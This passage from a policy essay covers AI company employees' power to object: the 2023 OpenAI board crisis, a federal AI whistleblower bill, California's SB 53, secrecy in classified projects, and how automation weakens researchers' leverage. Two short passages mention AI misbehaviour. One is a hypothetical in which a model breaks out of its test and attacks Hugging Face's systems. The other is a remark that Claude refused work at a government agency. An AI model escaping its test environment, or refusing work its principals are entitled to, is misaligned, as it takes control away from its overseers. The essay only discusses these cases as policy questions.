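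One person's resignation may have had a quicker effect in Washington. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune held talks on a safety bill that September, and people familiar with the talks said that the departure of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had largely motivated the senators' work (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the text.

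### What gives staff influence

AI company staff showed their power most clearly in a dispute unrelated to safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. If they had left, OpenAI would have kept its models but lost most of its ability to improve them. The board agreed to reinstate Altman within five days.

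The threat worked because the employees had scarce skills and could easily work elsewhere. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and California does not enforce contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. Almost everyone had also signed, so the board could not end the revolt by replacing a few ringleaders. The protests over military work were not nearly as unanimous. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were about one in twenty of Google's employees, though some of them were hard to replace.

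A researcher who has already sold some company shares can afford to resign, while one whose wealth is still in unsold shares has a strong reason to keep quiet. In 2023 OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. Their financial interests aligned with their loyalty to Altman, which was not true for Kokotajlo.

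Researchers who object also risk dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers who see it happen may stay silent.

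### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would make it easier for current and former employees and independent contractors to challenge retaliation. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

They could report two kinds of problem. One is a security weakness that might let someone steal an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. The other, which the bill calls an "AI violation", includes any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to be right, as long as they reasonably believed what they reported.

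The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act. It does not protect open letters or reports to newspapers, so Kokotajlo could have used it to tell a senator what worried him, but not to tell the public.

An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten or blacklist someone for a protected report. The employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. Companies could not use contracts or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away.

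The burden of proof could matter more than the money. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, under which employees need only show that their report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. That would help someone dismissed soon after raising a concern.

The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation law that gives people only 90 days to file the initial complaint, and the bill does not appear to change this deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year limit for bringing a claim, but that limit applies to the court case. An employee who spent four months negotiating a severance package might miss the earlier deadline and lose the claim.

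Senator Chuck Grassley has tried several ways to get the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passed. Last year 22 groups urged the Senate committee responsible for labour law to take it up, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he asked the Senate to approve his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but failed. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

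Such requests often fail whatever their merits. Two weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different AI bill, which would have required developers to build in a shutdown switch. He objected that nobody knew how many ordinary products it would affect (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Unless Congress adds Grassley's language to the defence bill or passes it separately before January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

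### California's law

California already has narrower protections under SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. The law also requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *October 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

| | Federal bill | California's SB 53 |
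|---|---|---|
| Status | Pending | In force |
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors, current and former | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes handling the risk of serious safety incidents |
| What danger they can report | A substantial and specific danger to safety, health or national security | A specific and substantial danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
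| Legal breaches they can report | Any federal law broken in AI work | Breaches of SB 53 itself |
| Internal channel | Protects internal reports but requires no special channel | Large developers must provide an anonymous one |

Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to show a gap in the legal protection of private employees who report dangers. They consider a case in which an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that a model might break out of its test and had told a government agency. Current federal law protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but it protects private employees mostly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws have the same gap, though New York's does not.

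SB 53 might not have helped either. An employee who expected the model to break into one company's systems would have struggled to argue that this could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. The law might also have excluded her if her team's duties did not include safety incidents. The federal bill would give her a better chance, but her employer could still dispute whether the danger was specific enough.

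### If the same work became classified

A government that classified frontier research would remove much of what makes these protests possible. Google's employees could read about Maven on internal mailing lists, argue over it and collect signatures, and the company said its software was for unclassified footage. In a compartmentalised project, most of them would not have known the work existed.

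Each researcher would need a security clearance, and non-citizens generally cannot get one. Losing the clearance would mean losing the job. If the government had merged the leading companies into one project, researchers who left would also have no comparable employer to join.

Researchers who left would still have to submit writing about their work for government review before publishing it, and this obligation usually lasts for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the earnings from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had skipped this review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets. OpenAI dropped its threat to Kokotajlo's shares after bad publicity, but the government can get a court to enforce its agreements.

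Today an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit. Someone who leaks defence secrets faces up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act, and courts do not accept the public interest as a defence. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending journalists a single report about Russian interference in the 2016 election.

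Grassley's bill would help only a little, because it protects only "lawful" acts and does not authorise disclosing classified information. Its permitted recipients include every member of Congress, but hardly any of them could lawfully hear about a waived programme. Cleared staff can go to an inspector general, but that channel excludes disagreements about policy, so a researcher who believed that the whole project was moving too fast might have no suitable channel for raising the concern.

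Some of these pressures could arrive without a government takeover. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill by senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and guard against insider threats, and to recertify this information at least every 90 days. Suppliers would also have to tell the Pentagon about any acute national security risk within 72 hours, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

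This could help Congress learn about dangers that a company would prefer to hide, but it could also encourage companies to treat critics as security risks. Model weights do need protection from spies. But Groves kept Szilard under surveillance for years after his agents had found nothing, and a company worried about losing a Pentagon contract might be similarly reluctant to clear an employee who had criticised it.

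Researchers would have the most influence just before such a project began, when the government would need their cooperation and they would not yet have signed anything. They could refuse to join unless Congress first created an independent board or a protected channel for dissent. After joining, they could still decline to vouch for unsafe work, as Los Alamos declined to do for the plant at Oak Ridge, though a manager can often find someone else who will.

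### When AI does the research

All this assumes that developers need human researchers. If an AI system can design experiments, write the code and interpret the results, a company can carry on without the researchers who object. Fewer people would also see what the company was doing, so fewer could report it. Davidson and his colleagues make a similar argument about coups.

There is already some evidence that AI is making researchers easier to replace. Programmers at leading AI companies now use models to write much of their code, and writing code was one of the main skills that made them expensive to replace. Copies of a model do not resign or join a competitor, and a company can run thousands of them at once.

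Companies' own accounts of how much this helps may be unreliable. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is little guide to how useful they are now, but it shows that people can badly misjudge the effect.

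Partial automation could give some employees more bargaining power. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and AI takes over 90% of their tasks, leaving 100 people to choose the experiments and check the results. If ten of them walked out, the laboratory would lose 10% of its research staff, compared with 1% before automation. Unchecked work may also pile up quickly because the AI produces it so fast.

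But managers would choose who stayed, and they could keep the hundred people least likely to object and pay them extremely well. A hundred people are also less likely than a thousand to include somebody who notices a problem and is willing to report it. And if AI learned to do the checking too, even the hundred would lose their influence.

An AI model can itself refuse work, as Claude did at one government agency. Such refusals can't replace human dissent, because whoever controls the model's training can usually train them away. They would help only if someone outside the project could inspect the training.

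The timing of automation therefore matters a lot for staff who want lasting safeguards. The Chicago scientists had largely finished their part of the bomb when they signed Szilard's petition in 1945, so the Army no longer needed much from them. AI companies may likewise need less from their researchers once AI systems can build the next generation. A law or an independent board obtained before then would not depend on the researchers remaining useful.

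### Should employees have a veto?

Google's decision to leave Maven angered many in the American military. General Joseph Dunford, then the country's most senior officer, said later in 2018 that he could not understand why technology companies would work in China but not with their own armed forces. His complaint rests on the principle that voters choose a government to decide how to defend the country. Google's engineers are unelected, richer and younger than most citizens, and live mainly in a few cities.

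Employees can also use their power badly. In 2023, OpenAI staff brought Altman back by threatening to leave, overruling a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. Whether or not the board had good reasons for removing him, it could not carry out its decision. Employees with enough power to act as a check on dangerous AI may also use that power against the people responsible for oversight.

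This objection is weaker against people who only refuse to do the work themselves. The 4,000 Google employees did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to analyse drone video, because it hired other companies. Researchers could veto a programme only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills refused. That is possible in a field with so few experts, but they have never agreed closely enough to try.

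An employee who reports a danger to Congress or a regulator is also hardly exercising a veto, because elected officials then decide what to do. Many disputes do not involve public policy. An engineer who objects to her company releasing a model, for example, is disagreeing with an executive who is also unelected.
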